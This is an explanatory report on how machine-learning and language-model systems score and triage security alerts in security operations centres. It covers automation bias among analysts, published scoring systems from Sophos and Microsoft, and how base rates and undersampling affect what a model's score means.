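# Machine-learning triage of security alerts and the judgement of the analysts who review it

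## How a security alert reaches a person

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for signs of attack and deals with the attacks it finds. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a yearly survey by the security-training company SANS, describes the typical SOC as having ten full-time staff and usually operating 24 hours a day.

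Ten people cannot read everything that thousands of machines do, so software monitors the machines. When activity matches a rule or looks unusual, a detection tool creates a record called an alert. Software or a person then decides whether to close the alert, investigate it or escalate it, which means passing it to an analyst or to a more senior one. This first decision is called triage. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past examples, now make part of this decision, as do language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. An analyst in a security operations centre (SOC) that uses these models judges both the alert and a model's assessment of it at the same time.

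### From log entry to closed ticket

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs). One of them had a customer that sold an item called "drop table", presumably a fold-down side table, and every sale raised an alert for SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a website's input. "Drop table" is the command that deletes a table of data. In a SOC with current tools, this false alert would follow the same route as a serious one.

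A security alert starts as a log entry. Firewalls, servers, laptops and network monitors record the activity they handle, and a detection rule, also called a signature, compares that activity with a pattern. For example, a rule might match a few words in network traffic, whatever text surrounds them. A furniture order containing those words would then raise an alert.

The alert goes next to a central log platform, called a SIEM (security information and event management). According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the platform gathers logs from across the network, reconciles their formats (the same field may be "src_ip" in one source and "sourceAddress" in another), aligns their timestamps and looks for connections between them. It can analyse only the logs it receives, so if an organisation forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory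 servers, the SIEM has a blind spot on the other two.

If the SOC has a triage model, it runs at this point. It takes an alert that a detection tool has already raised and attaches a score, a rank or a label. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, distinguish this downstream screening from the upstream detection that creates alerts. A triage model therefore cannot catch an attack for which no tool raised an alert.

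Then the alert waits in a queue for an analyst. Respondents to a survey in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) put the average wait at 55 minutes and the median at 23. (Kohgadai directs product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells an AI system for this work.) The alert is usually opened by a first-line analyst, often a junior one, who follows a playbook, a written procedure for that type of alert. The analyst checks whether the activity is still going on, what else ran on the machine, and whether the business has an innocent reason for the activity. In this case, the analyst judges the alert benign because the customer sells furniture, records that verdict, and closes the ticket.

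The alert does not contain that last fact, and such facts are easily lost. Another of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described the team trying to explain a flood of unusual network traffic. The cause was a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about. The networking team, who sat next to the analysts, did not know either.

An alert that the first line cannot explain goes to a second-line analyst, who investigates incidents. A third line does forensic work and hunts for attacks that raised no alert. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed an intrusion at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a misconfigured database server, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. The attacker then used the server to scan at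 least 250 outside machines and try 1,069 web logins, which set off more than a thousand alerts. Analysts disconnected the server and opened a ticket. On 23 December they were restoring a copy of the server for forensics. The center's security operations team took an average of 53 days to investigate a successful attack.

### What counts as a false alarm

A *false positive* is an alert raised when no attack or other security event is happening, and a *false negative* is the absence of an alert when one is happening. Triage models also make both errors, by labelling harmless alerts malicious or real attacks benign. Two measures track these errors. *Precision* is the share of alerts labelled malicious that are real attacks, and *recall* is the share of real attacks that are labelled malicious.

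Many of the alerts that analysts close are *benign triggers*, which are correct detections of activity that turns out to be harmless or that the organisation has chosen to accept. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of rules that detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java, a common software platform. The rules are right every time, but they produce a large number of alerts because many companies run old Java for business reasons. The furniture alert, by contrast, is better classed as a false positive, since there was no database command to detect. SOC staff do not always distinguish between the two. The analyst whose remark gave *99% False Positives* its title said that 99% of alerts were false positives, but Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were benign triggers.

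Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the Illinois centre's monitor raised between 2018 and 2022. About 49% were benign triggers. At least 27% were attack attempts, meaning real hostile activity that failed to do damage. Only 0.01% were tied to successful attacks. Of eleven successful attacks in the period, four raised no network alert. The percentages will differ elsewhere, because the data come from one research facility with an unusually open network and exclude alerts from software on individual machines.

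Benign triggers are the hard case for a triage model. One interviewee described them as activity that shows up in the same way as malware would. If the difference lies in a business arrangement that no log records, a model given only the alert cannot find it, but an analyst might.

### Why SOCs put models into the chain

The usual explanation is the volume of alerts, and most of the current figures for it come from companies that sell a remedy. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey of organisations that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted for Crogl. Kohgadai's survey of 250 people was for Prophet Security. Kelly's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, and Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports a Vectra AI survey of 1,450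 security professionals.

| Figure reported by | Company behind it | Alerts a day | Alerts not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpective | Crogl | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Kohgadai | Prophet Security | about 100 (median), near 1,000 (mean) | 28% (mean), 22% (median) |
| Kelly | Dropzone AI | not given | 55% |
| Techzine | Vectra AI | not given | 63% |
| Yang and colleagues | none (university-led measurement) | 24,000 to 134,000 | not given |

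These figures vary too widely for any one of them to represent the rest. Part of the variation probably comes from counting at different stages. Some practitioners reserve "alert" for the output of a single tool and use "alarm" for what the SIEM produces after combining several alerts, so a hundred items in a queue may represent thousands of raw records. The Illinois figures count raw network alerts, some of which an automatic system handled by blocking the sender.

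SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, cites the 2025 SANS survey as finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. These often-repeated figures deserve particular caution because neither appears in the survey report that Crowley published.

The case for automation still holds because it rests more on arithmetic than on surveys. In the same SANS paper's example, 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each take 750 hours, or about 94 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Ten minutes is a conservative estimate, since Kohgadai's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average.

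Under that load, SOCs leave alerts uninvestigated or stop generating them. In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter, and 40% said they had switched off a detection rule, or might, because they lacked the staff to follow up its alerts. Kohgadai also cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they control. Many alerts spend longer than that waiting and under investigation.

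### Scoring, investigating and closing

"AI in the SOC" covers three jobs that change the analyst's role in different ways. A model that *scores* alerts changes their order, but a person still works out what each one means. A triage agent, a language model that queries security tools about an alert, *investigates* it and gives the analyst a verdict with written reasons. In automatic closure, the model *closes* the alert without anyone looking at it, so any mistake stays hidden until someone checks the closed alerts or the attack is discovered another way.

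No 2026 survey measures the use of scoring on its own. The nearest figure is an upper limit from *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which had 444 respondents and was sponsored by a security vendor, Horizon3.ai. In that survey, 79% used AI or machine learning of some kind, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. Use outside a workflow could mean as little as an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot. Figures from narrower questions are lower. In the Ponemon survey, 57% of organisations with a SOC had deployed AI in it, and 40% of Kohgadai's respondents were running it.

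The best available figure for investigation comes from Dropzone AI, which found that 39% of its respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. Dropzone sells a product that does this, and respondents may have interpreted "autonomous" broadly. SANS Institute (2026) asked 536 practitioners about AI in security work generally, in a survey sponsored by fourteen vendors, and only 27% described their deployment as mature production.

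Automatic closure is rarer, and the evidence for it is indirect. Of the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57% require a person to review every verdict before closure. The other 43%, about 17% of everyone surveyed, apparently let some alerts close unreviewed. None let the system act entirely without supervision. Thirty per cent let it carry out low-risk actions by itself and another 13% also allowed medium-risk ones, but the published figures do not show whether closing an alert counts as an action. Closing an alert is easy to treat as low-risk because nothing visible happens, but if the alert was real, closing it does more harm than any other step in the chain.

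### Automation bias, complacency and justified trust

An analyst who sees a machine's verdict alongside the evidence can rely too much on the verdict. The terms for this come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, especially in aviation and healthcare. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 analysis separated the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), disuse and abuse.

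*Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, takes over, describe it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two errors:

- An **omission error** is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A model scores an alert near zero, and the analyst passes over it although two other alerts from the same laptop would have given the attack away.
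- A **commission error** is following a wrong flag. A triage agent labels a nightly backup as data theft, and the analyst disconnects the server.

The distinction between omission and commission errors fits a warning light better than a triage agent. A light is either on or off, but an agent that misses an attack writes "benign" and explains why. An analyst who agrees has overlooked an attack, as in an omission error, by following explicit advice, as in a commission error. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that fluent text of this kind makes people more likely to accept it uncritically, because it reduces the effort they put into forming another interpretation.

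*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines *complacency* as monitoring an automated system less often than some proper rate, with worse performance as a result. The definition presupposes that someone has set that rate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they do on most shifts in a SOC. A team lead who means to sample the automatically closed alerts every week but does so only once a quarter is complacent by this definition if attacks slip through in between.

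The two overlap, since an analyst who stops looking at the evidence will also miss things, but looking does not always prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes findings that some people follow wrong advice even after reviewing all the information that would refute it.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To an observer, it can look just like automation bias, because an analyst who accepts 200 verdicts in a row may have checked all of them or none. Relying too little on a tool can also do harm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that before card data was stolen from the American retailer Target in 2013, a new detection tool found the malware and staff in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where no one acted on it.

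Security companies often propose education as the way to get analysts to rely on models appropriately. In SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs*, Nicole Carignan of Darktrace says practitioners must understand how the underlying machine-learning techniques function, and Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd says analysts must know how the models work and where their limits lie. This report uses *model literacy* to mean working knowledge of how a triage model produces its output and where it fails. Matt Bromiley, who wrote the SANS AI survey and teaches for SANS, is more guarded in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*. He thinks analysts can learn failure modes and what to verify in a classroom, but have to learn how much to doubt a given output through practice. It would take experiments to show whether analysts with model literacy make better decisions,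 and neither Carignan nor Ellis cites one.

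## How a scoring model ranks alerts

A scoring model reduces each alert to a list of facts, combines those facts into one number and sorts the queue by that number. Its builders choose which facts it receives and which past cases it learns from. Most of what goes right or wrong with a score results from one of those choices.

### From alert to queue position

The facts a scoring model uses are called *features*. Suppose a program named sync.exe starts at two in the morning on an accounting server, under an administrator's account, and a detection rule fires. The features might describe the rule (its name and severity), the host (a server with financial records), the account (privileged, meaning it can change system settings), rarity (three machines in the company ran this program last month) and history (analysts investigated 4% of this rule's earlier alerts). Only the features affect the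 score, so if the accounting department bought sync.exe last week, the model can't take that into account unless a feature records the purchase.

Some models rely mostly on how analysts handled earlier alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that the security company Sophos runs in a SOC serving many client organisations. For each new alert, AACT looks up how often analysts investigated earlier alerts of the same category over the past day, week and month, both at this client and at all clients. It looks up similar rates for every machine, account and address in the alert and keeps the highest. It also uses the time since the category last appeared. Only four features come from the alert's own content, such as the number of machines, accounts and other items in it.

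Turcotte and colleagues chose this design because details go out of date. An internet address that belongs to an attacker this week may be harmless the next, so a model that memorised addresses would need frequent retraining. AACT instead receives a rate that changes as analysts work.

The model also needs *labels*, the answers it should have given on past alerts. AACT's label records whether an analyst put the alert into an investigation. Strictly speaking, the score therefore predicts whether Sophos's analysts would investigate an alert, which doesn't prove that an attack took place. A yes-or-no label also leaves out why an analyst decided against investigating. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) sorts alerts that need no action into four kinds: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, faulty data, and too little evidence to decide. With a yes-or-no label, the model is trained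 to treat all four the same way, although in the last case the analyst never found out what had happened.

During *training*, software adjusts the model to make its outputs match the labels on past alerts as closely as possible. AACT uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Ndichu and colleagues found that tree methods are common in alert screening and that neural networks offer little advantage on alerts stored as rows and columns. Builders then have to test the model on alerts newer than the ones it learned from. If they shuffle old and new alerts together, the model learns trends that appeared after some of the test alerts, and it performs better in testing than it will in later use.

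Once deployed, AACT scores a new alert in about three seconds and shows the analyst a "threat score" from 0 to 10, above the features that influenced it most. An alert's position in the queue also depends on what else is waiting. An alert that scores 6 might be first on a quiet Sunday and fortieth during a wave of phishing. AACT closes any alert that scores below a set threshold.

### Adding up a score

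Logistic regression, one of the simplest scoring models, adds up a contribution from each feature. The contributions are in *log-odds*, because a sum of probabilities could exceed 100%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false.

Suppose that 0.5% of a SOC's alerts are real attacks. This share is the *base rate*, the chance of an attack before anyone looks at the features. The odds are 1 to 199, and the log-odds are ln(1/199), or about −5.3. With invented weights, the sync.exe alert might then score as follows:

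| Feature | Contribution | Total so far | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base rate) | | −5.3 | 0.5% |
| Rare program | +1.9 | −3.4 | about 3% |
| Privileged account | +1.2 | −2.2 | about 10% |
| Known scheduled job | −2.0 | −4.2 | about 1.5% |

The last column comes from the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). Without the scheduled job, the alert has a 10% chance of being an attack and probably sits near the top of the queue. The scheduled job lowers that chance to 1.5%, so the alert may wait all day.

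A contribution is the amount by which one feature changes this model's total, not a number of percentage points. The rare program multiplies the odds by about 6.7 regardless of the order in which the features are counted. It raises the chance from 0.5% to about 3% if it is counted first, but from about 1.6% to 10% if it is counted after the privileged account.

The −2.0 contribution comes from past alerts, and nobody has examined sync.exe itself. Among past alerts with otherwise similar features, those from known scheduled jobs were labelled "attack" less often. If an intruder edits a scheduled job to run their own program, the resulting alert may get the same subtraction as one from the nightly backup. An analyst who sees "known scheduled job" under a low score can check whether the job still does what it did when someone approved it. If it doesn't, the subtraction has no basis and the chance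 goes back to about 10%.

The weights also depend on one another. Administrators run unusual programs more often than other staff, so "rare program" and "privileged account" tend to occur together, and training can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the total. The +1.2 therefore doesn't measure how dangerous privileged accounts are.

Tree models such as AACT do not add features up in this way, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Builders can still divide the output among the features with *Shapley values*, which average the change each feature makes over all the orders in which the features could be added. Turcotte and colleagues did this for AACT and found that the most influential feature was the rate at which analysts had investigated the same category of alert at the same client. A score from such a model therefore largely reflects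 what colleagues did with similar alerts, so a low score gives little independent support to an analyst who already thinks "we always close these".

### Four designs

Some classifiers, such as AACT, learn from analysts' past decisions, so a SOC produces the training labels as a by-product of its normal work. The model learns local patterns that no vendor could know, for instance that one client's vulnerability scanner sets off the same rule every Tuesday. However, it needs a long and well-kept history, and Wei and colleagues warn that such models can fail on patterns absent from that history.

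A complex model may also catch only slightly more malicious alerts than a simple one. Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with a baseline that scores each alert by the share of earlier alerts in its category that were malicious, using alerts from test networks at the Austrian Institute of Technology. With the same number of alerts removed from the queue, AACT caught 91% of the malicious ones and the baseline caught 88%. They attribute the small gap to the test data being cleaner than real alerts, and AACT outperformed a similar baseline on Sophos's own data.

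**Anomaly scores** need no labels. A common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate an alert from the rest. Unusual alerts take fewer splits to separate and get higher scores. In principle, the method can pick out an attack nobody has seen before, but as Ndichu and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish a new threat from a new but harmless event.

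In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a simple scoring method, which treats rare types of alert as riskier, on eight sets of alerts. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking 0.5 and an exactly reversed ranking 0. Scoring by rarity averaged 0.48 at best. Two of the eight sets record the same simulated attack on the same network, but rarity scored 0.99 on the network alerts and 0.07 on the alerts from individual machines. The likely reason is that the attack was not rare on the machines, where it caused 7,661 of 23,116 alerts, compared with 44 of 9,186 network alerts.

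In risk-based alerting, each alert adds points to a user or machine, and an analyst reviews the alerts only when the total passes a limit. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. None of these is worth an analyst's time alone, but all three on one machine within a day suggest an infection and stolen data. The method needs no training data, and anyone can read the rules.

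Uetz and colleagues used these rules to rank individual alerts by combining five assumptions about what makes an alert risky. The most useful was variety, where several different rules fire on the same machine within an hour. A burst of alerts within a minute came next, followed by the rule's severity level, while rarity and irregular timing contributed least. The combined score reached an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for sorting by severity. In one set with 51 attack alerts among 1,819, the combined score put 50 of the 51 in the top tenth of the queue, where sorting by severity would put about eight.

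Much of that advantage depends on including alerts that arrive later. The 0.92 comes from time windows centred on each alert, so with a one-hour window the analyst waits half an hour for the score. When Uetz and colleagues counted only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely above the figure for severity. They consider the delay manageable. It seems less manageable given CrowdStrike's estimate that an intruder spreads in 29 minutes, although a SOC could show a provisional score at once and revise it as more alerts come in. Also, seven of the eight sets come from test networks with simulated users.

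Even so, a more elaborate model can do worse than simple counting. *CT0* (2026) describes a security model built as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. In one test, the experimenters collected 1.6 million of the Austrian alerts into about 47,000 groups. The model received rule names and rough counts and had to choose a quarter of the groups for review. Its choice contained 6% of the groups linked to attacks. Sorting by the number of alerts found 42%, and a random quarter would have found about 25%.

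**Learning to rank.** A learning-to-rank model is trained directly on the order in which alerts should be opened, which the designs above address only indirectly. In a common version, experts mark which of two alerts should come first. Training then adjusts the scores so that the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))) gives a high probability that the preferred alert, with score *s*₁, outranks the other, with score *s*₂. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 50 to every score would leave the queue unchanged, so a score by itself does not estimate the chance of an attack.

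This design fits the job best, but there is little data to train it on. Analysts record verdicts far more often than they record which of two alerts was more urgent. Ndichu and colleagues found that most studies of alert prioritisation still measure how well a model classifies alerts, because the available data does not allow them to measure how well it ranks them.

### Scoring systems at Sophos and Microsoft

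In a 2021 company post, *That Escalated Quickly*, Sophos introduced a boosted-tree model that scored incidents (groups of related alerts) and dropped many false ones. Gelman, Taoufiq and colleagues (2023) reported in a research paper of the same name that the system suppressed 54% of false positives, kept 95.1% of what needed action, and cut the time to respond to real incidents by 22.9%. It therefore lost about one in twenty of the cases that needed action, which is a lot for a system that removes alerts from view.

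AACT followed, and its main change was to use analysts' recent decisions as features as well as labels. Its developers started with 1.2 million alerts from six months. After they set aside 729,000 that an earlier version of the system had closed, 474,000 remained, and analysts had investigated about a third of those. They then ran AACT for six months in Sophos's live SOC, where it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To estimate how many it closed wrongly, they sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed. AACT missed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one a week for each client. For all but two of the missed alerts, the same attack had raised other alerts that AACT scored correctly.

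This is the best field evidence for a scoring model among the systems described here, because Turcotte and colleagues measured the model's misses in live use. But the estimate relies on the sampled analysts being right, so it will not include attacks that both they and the model miss.

Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk by Labrèche, follows two weeks of data through the system. Detection tools turned 11.8 trillion events into 2.6 billion alerts. Grouping duplicates and suppressing known harmless activity left 211 million. The next step kept only the 138,917 that the detection tools had marked high or critical. A scoring model of the same type as AACT closed 57,344 of those, leaving 81,573, fewer than 50 per client on average. The model closed about 40% of the alerts it scored, but it scored fewer than one in a thousand of those left after suppression.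 The rest were never the starting point for a review, because the detection tools had rated them below high, and they served only as background to other alerts.

Microsoft first worked on predicting the verdict on an incident, and later on predicting its urgency. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that recommends one of three grades for an incident: true positive, false positive or benign positive (Microsoft's term for a benign trigger). The system used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Microsoft trained it on grades from customers' own analysts and retrained it every week. Averaged over the three grades and twelve regions, precision was 0.87 and recall 0.86. Microsoft showed customers a recommendation only where it expected the system to be right at least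 90% of the time, which covered 41% of incidents.

Freitas and Gharib say the model rarely grades a true positive as one of the harmless kinds, and give a figure of 2.4%. That is a share of all incidents in the region they examined, not of true positives. Of the 1,149 true positives in their table, the model graded 220 (19%) as harmless, so an analyst who reads 2.4% as the chance of missing an attack would underestimate it by a factor of eight. The table describes the model before Microsoft held back its less certain recommendations, so customers would have seen fewer of these errors.

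The successor addresses a different problem. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, point out that a real attack can still be low priority if it does little damage, so their system ranks incidents by urgency and leaves the verdict to later steps, where analysts may have guided response or a language-model agent to help them. It borrows its method from search engines. Each incident becomes a collection of components, such as a detector's name, an attack technique or an important server, and its score is a sum over the components:

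score = Σ (rarity of the component × damped count of the component)

To get a component's rarity, the model divides the number of incidents across all customers by the number that contain the component, and takes the natural logarithm. A component found in one incident in a thousand gets about 6.9, and one found in half of them gets 0.7. The damping prevents a noisy detector from dominating the queue. With a setting common in search engines, ten occurrences in an incident of average length count only about twice as much as one. Security researchers then multiply the rarity by a factor between 0.1 and 2, mostly to reduce the weight of components that are rare but unimportant. The score is a sum, so the "priority factors" the analyst sees are its largest terms. This makes the explanation as clear as the one in the sync.exe example, although the total is not a probability.

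Across 1,000 customer organisations, expert reviewers approved 92.8% of the incidents that the system ranked in the top ten. This figure measures precision only at the top of the queue, so an urgent incident ranked fiftieth would not lower it. After launch, analysts opened alert details 17.5% more often than they did in queues sorted by severity. This is evidence that the ranking attracts attention, but not that analysts found more attacks. Freitas and colleagues also released expert priority labels for 9,980 real incidents, the first public set of its kind, which provides some of the data that had been missing for learning to rank.

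### Where scores go wrong

A model that learns from analysts also learns their errors. In AACT, an error can affect scores almost at once because the system updates its counts of analysts' decisions within five minutes. If an analyst wrongly closes three alerts about the same account, the next alert about that account may score lower before anyone retrains the model. Both of AACT's complete misses came from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts' labels and to categories on which several analysts agree.

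Labels can also mislead when each analyst has applied them sensibly. Freitas and Gharib found that 81% of their model's errors involved the benign-positive grade, mainly because SOCs have no standard definition of it and its use varies, sometimes within one team. When most alerts of a type are correctly labelled as false, the model can also give a real one a low score. In the case that Sophos traced through its two weeks of data, a password-stealing program had infected a customer's machine. Two alerts explicitly reported malware, but both got low scores, probably because alerts of that type are often false. Analysts found the infection through two other alerts, about possible password theft, and recognised the malware alerts as real only when they saw the alerts together.

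**Missing labels.** When a model closes an alert, no analyst labels it. If the builders then treat the alert as harmless in the next round of training, the model learns from its own output and becomes more confident in its existing decisions. Sophos avoids this by leaving such alerts out of training and sending a sample of them to people. The problem is milder for alerts that people close. Sophos immediately labels an alert "benign" if an analyst does not investigate it, and the label stays until somebody corrects it. Turcotte and colleagues report that customers point out most wrong labels before the next training, but customers can only report attacks that they notice.

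Microsoft trained its guided response system only on incidents that analysts had graded. Analysts grade some types of incident more often than others, so Freitas and Gharib acknowledge some bias in the trained model. A SOC that seldom records verdicts on cloud logins, for example, will probably get less reliable scores for them.

The link between features and attacks drifts when a company replaces its software or attackers change their methods. A new backup program may look like data theft on every server for a week, and an attacker may switch to a tool that administrators use every day. Builders respond by retraining the model. Sophos's 2021 system adjusted itself to new alert types and formats, and Microsoft's ranking system retrains daily on the last 30 days of data. Some systems also monitor their predictions and start retraining when the pattern shifts. However, retraining cannot supply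 correct labels for a new attack if analysts are still closing its alerts as harmless.

**Rare attacks.** Turcotte and colleagues sorted their alerts into 4,002 categories, 2,246 of which covered 99.8% of the alerts. The other 1,756 averaged one or two alerts each, and a model can learn almost nothing from a category with one past example. Some of these small categories are only badly formatted titles.

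An analyst would not guess from the score how a system handles detectors or categories with little or no history. Guided response merged all detectors with fewer than ten alerts into one generic value, so the model could not distinguish a detector for a rare and serious attack from an experimental rule that had fired twice. Microsoft's newer ranking system ignores any component that was not in its training data until it is retrained. In AACT, a category that is new to a client gets an investigation rate of zero for that client, the same as a category that analysts have always closed, and the model has to use other features, such as the rate at other clients, to distinguish the two.

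A system can also leave an alert unscored. DeepCASE, an older system that Turcotte and colleagues tested on the Austrian data, does this when an alert isn't similar enough to any in its history. It left about 8,600 of the roughly 127,000 alerts in each test unscored, and three-quarters of those were malicious. An analyst whose system always gives a score can get some of the same benefit by checking how many past alerts of that type the score is based on.

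## What a score says about the chance of an attack

An alert with a score of 0.90 may have a chance near 4% of being an attack, although an analyst will probably read the score as a 90% chance. The analyst can work out the true chance with simple multiplication and division, but needs to know how common attacks are among the alerts the model receives and what kind of number the model produces.

### Ten thousand alerts

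A hypothetical SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day, 50 of them real attacks, so its base rate is 0.5%. Its triage model has a recall of 90%, which means it escalates 45 of the 50 attacks. The model also has a *false-positive rate* of 2%, so it escalates 199 of the 9,950 harmless alerts.

| | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Closed | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
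| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 45 out of 244, or about 18%, so more than four in five escalated alerts are harmless. This is consistent with the 2% false positive rate, which is the share of harmless alerts that are escalated. A buyer who hears "2% false positives" from a vendor should ask whether that is a share of harmless alerts or of escalated ones.

Accuracy, the share of all alerts that the model handles correctly, is 98% here. It is a poor guide, because a program that closed every alert would be 99.5% accurate.

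The 9,756 closed alerts include 5 attacks, about one in 1,950. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which evaluates triage by language models, measures this with *negative predictive value*, the share of closed alerts that really are harmless. In the example it is 99.95%. Closing every alert would give 99.5%, so the figure needs to be read together with recall. The investigation load, the share of alerts that go to an analyst, is also useful, and is 2.4% here.

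Bayes' rule gives the same precision without a table. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The version in odds is easier to use by hand:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × (*r* / *f*)

Before the model's verdict, the odds that an alert is an attack are 1 to 199. The model escalates 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless alerts, so an escalation multiplies the odds by 45 (0.90 / 0.02). The odds become 45 to 199, which is again a probability of 18%. The model closes 10% of attacks and 98% of harmless alerts, so a closure multiplies the original odds by about a tenth (0.10 / 0.98), to about 1 to 1,950.

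The multiplier is a *likelihood ratio*. It stays the same when only the base rate changes, a fact that *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) builds on. The same model can therefore have very different precision in different SOCs. Its precision would be 83% if 10% of alerts were attacks, but less than half a per cent if 0.01% were, which is the share of network alerts that Yang and colleagues tied to successful attacks at the Illinois centre.

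### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) brought this argument to computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The *base-rate fallacy* is the habit of ignoring how rare the condition is.

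Axelsson then imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from an attack. Suppose that a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000. It raises 10 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and only 2% of its alarms are real.

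Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector more than its ability to catch attacks does. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 18% to 20%, but halving the false-positive rate would lift it to 31%.

Axelsson had to guess the base rate. A triage model also has an easier task than the hypothetical detector in Axelsson's argument, because it receives only events that a detection tool has already flagged. But Ndichu and colleagues still count the base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

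In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. An analyst with 18% precision is far past that point, since 82% of the alerts they escalate are false, although an escalated alert usually comes with more evidence than a warning light.

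A recent test shows how the base rate affects precision. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) ran a conventional signature engine combined with a small neural network on five days of labelled network traffic from a public benchmark. On Wednesday, 36% of connections were attacks, and estimated precision was 99.7%. On Thursday, only 0.5% were attacks, and precision fell to 55%, although recall was still about 98%. Part of the fall came from the false-positive rate, which roughly doubled to 0.4%, but even at Wednesday's rate, Thursday's precision would have been only about 74%. The network had trained on examples of every attack type from all the days, so both days' precision figures are probably better than a SOC could expect.

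### Why 0.90 need not mean 90%

Because attacks are rare, builders often even out the training data by keeping all the attacks and only a random sample of the harmless alerts, which is called *undersampling*. This makes training faster and the model less likely to neglect the rare class. However, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford explain in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) that the model then generally overstates the probability of the rare outcome on real data.

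Suppose that the builders trained the model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, and that training alerts with a score of 0.90 included 9 attacks for every harmless alert. The real queue has 199 harmless alerts for every attack, so each harmless alert in the training data stands for 199 real ones. The odds that a real alert with this score is an attack are therefore 9 to 199, which is a chance of 9/208, or about 4%.

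In general:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

With balanced training data and a 0.5% base rate, the corrections are:

| Score from the model | Corrected chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 33% |
| 0.995 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 83% |

Scores that look almost the same on a screen can therefore correspond to very different chances of an attack. A score of 0.99 means a one-in-three chance and a score of 0.999 means a five-in-six chance, and an interface that rounds both to 99% or 100% hides this difference.

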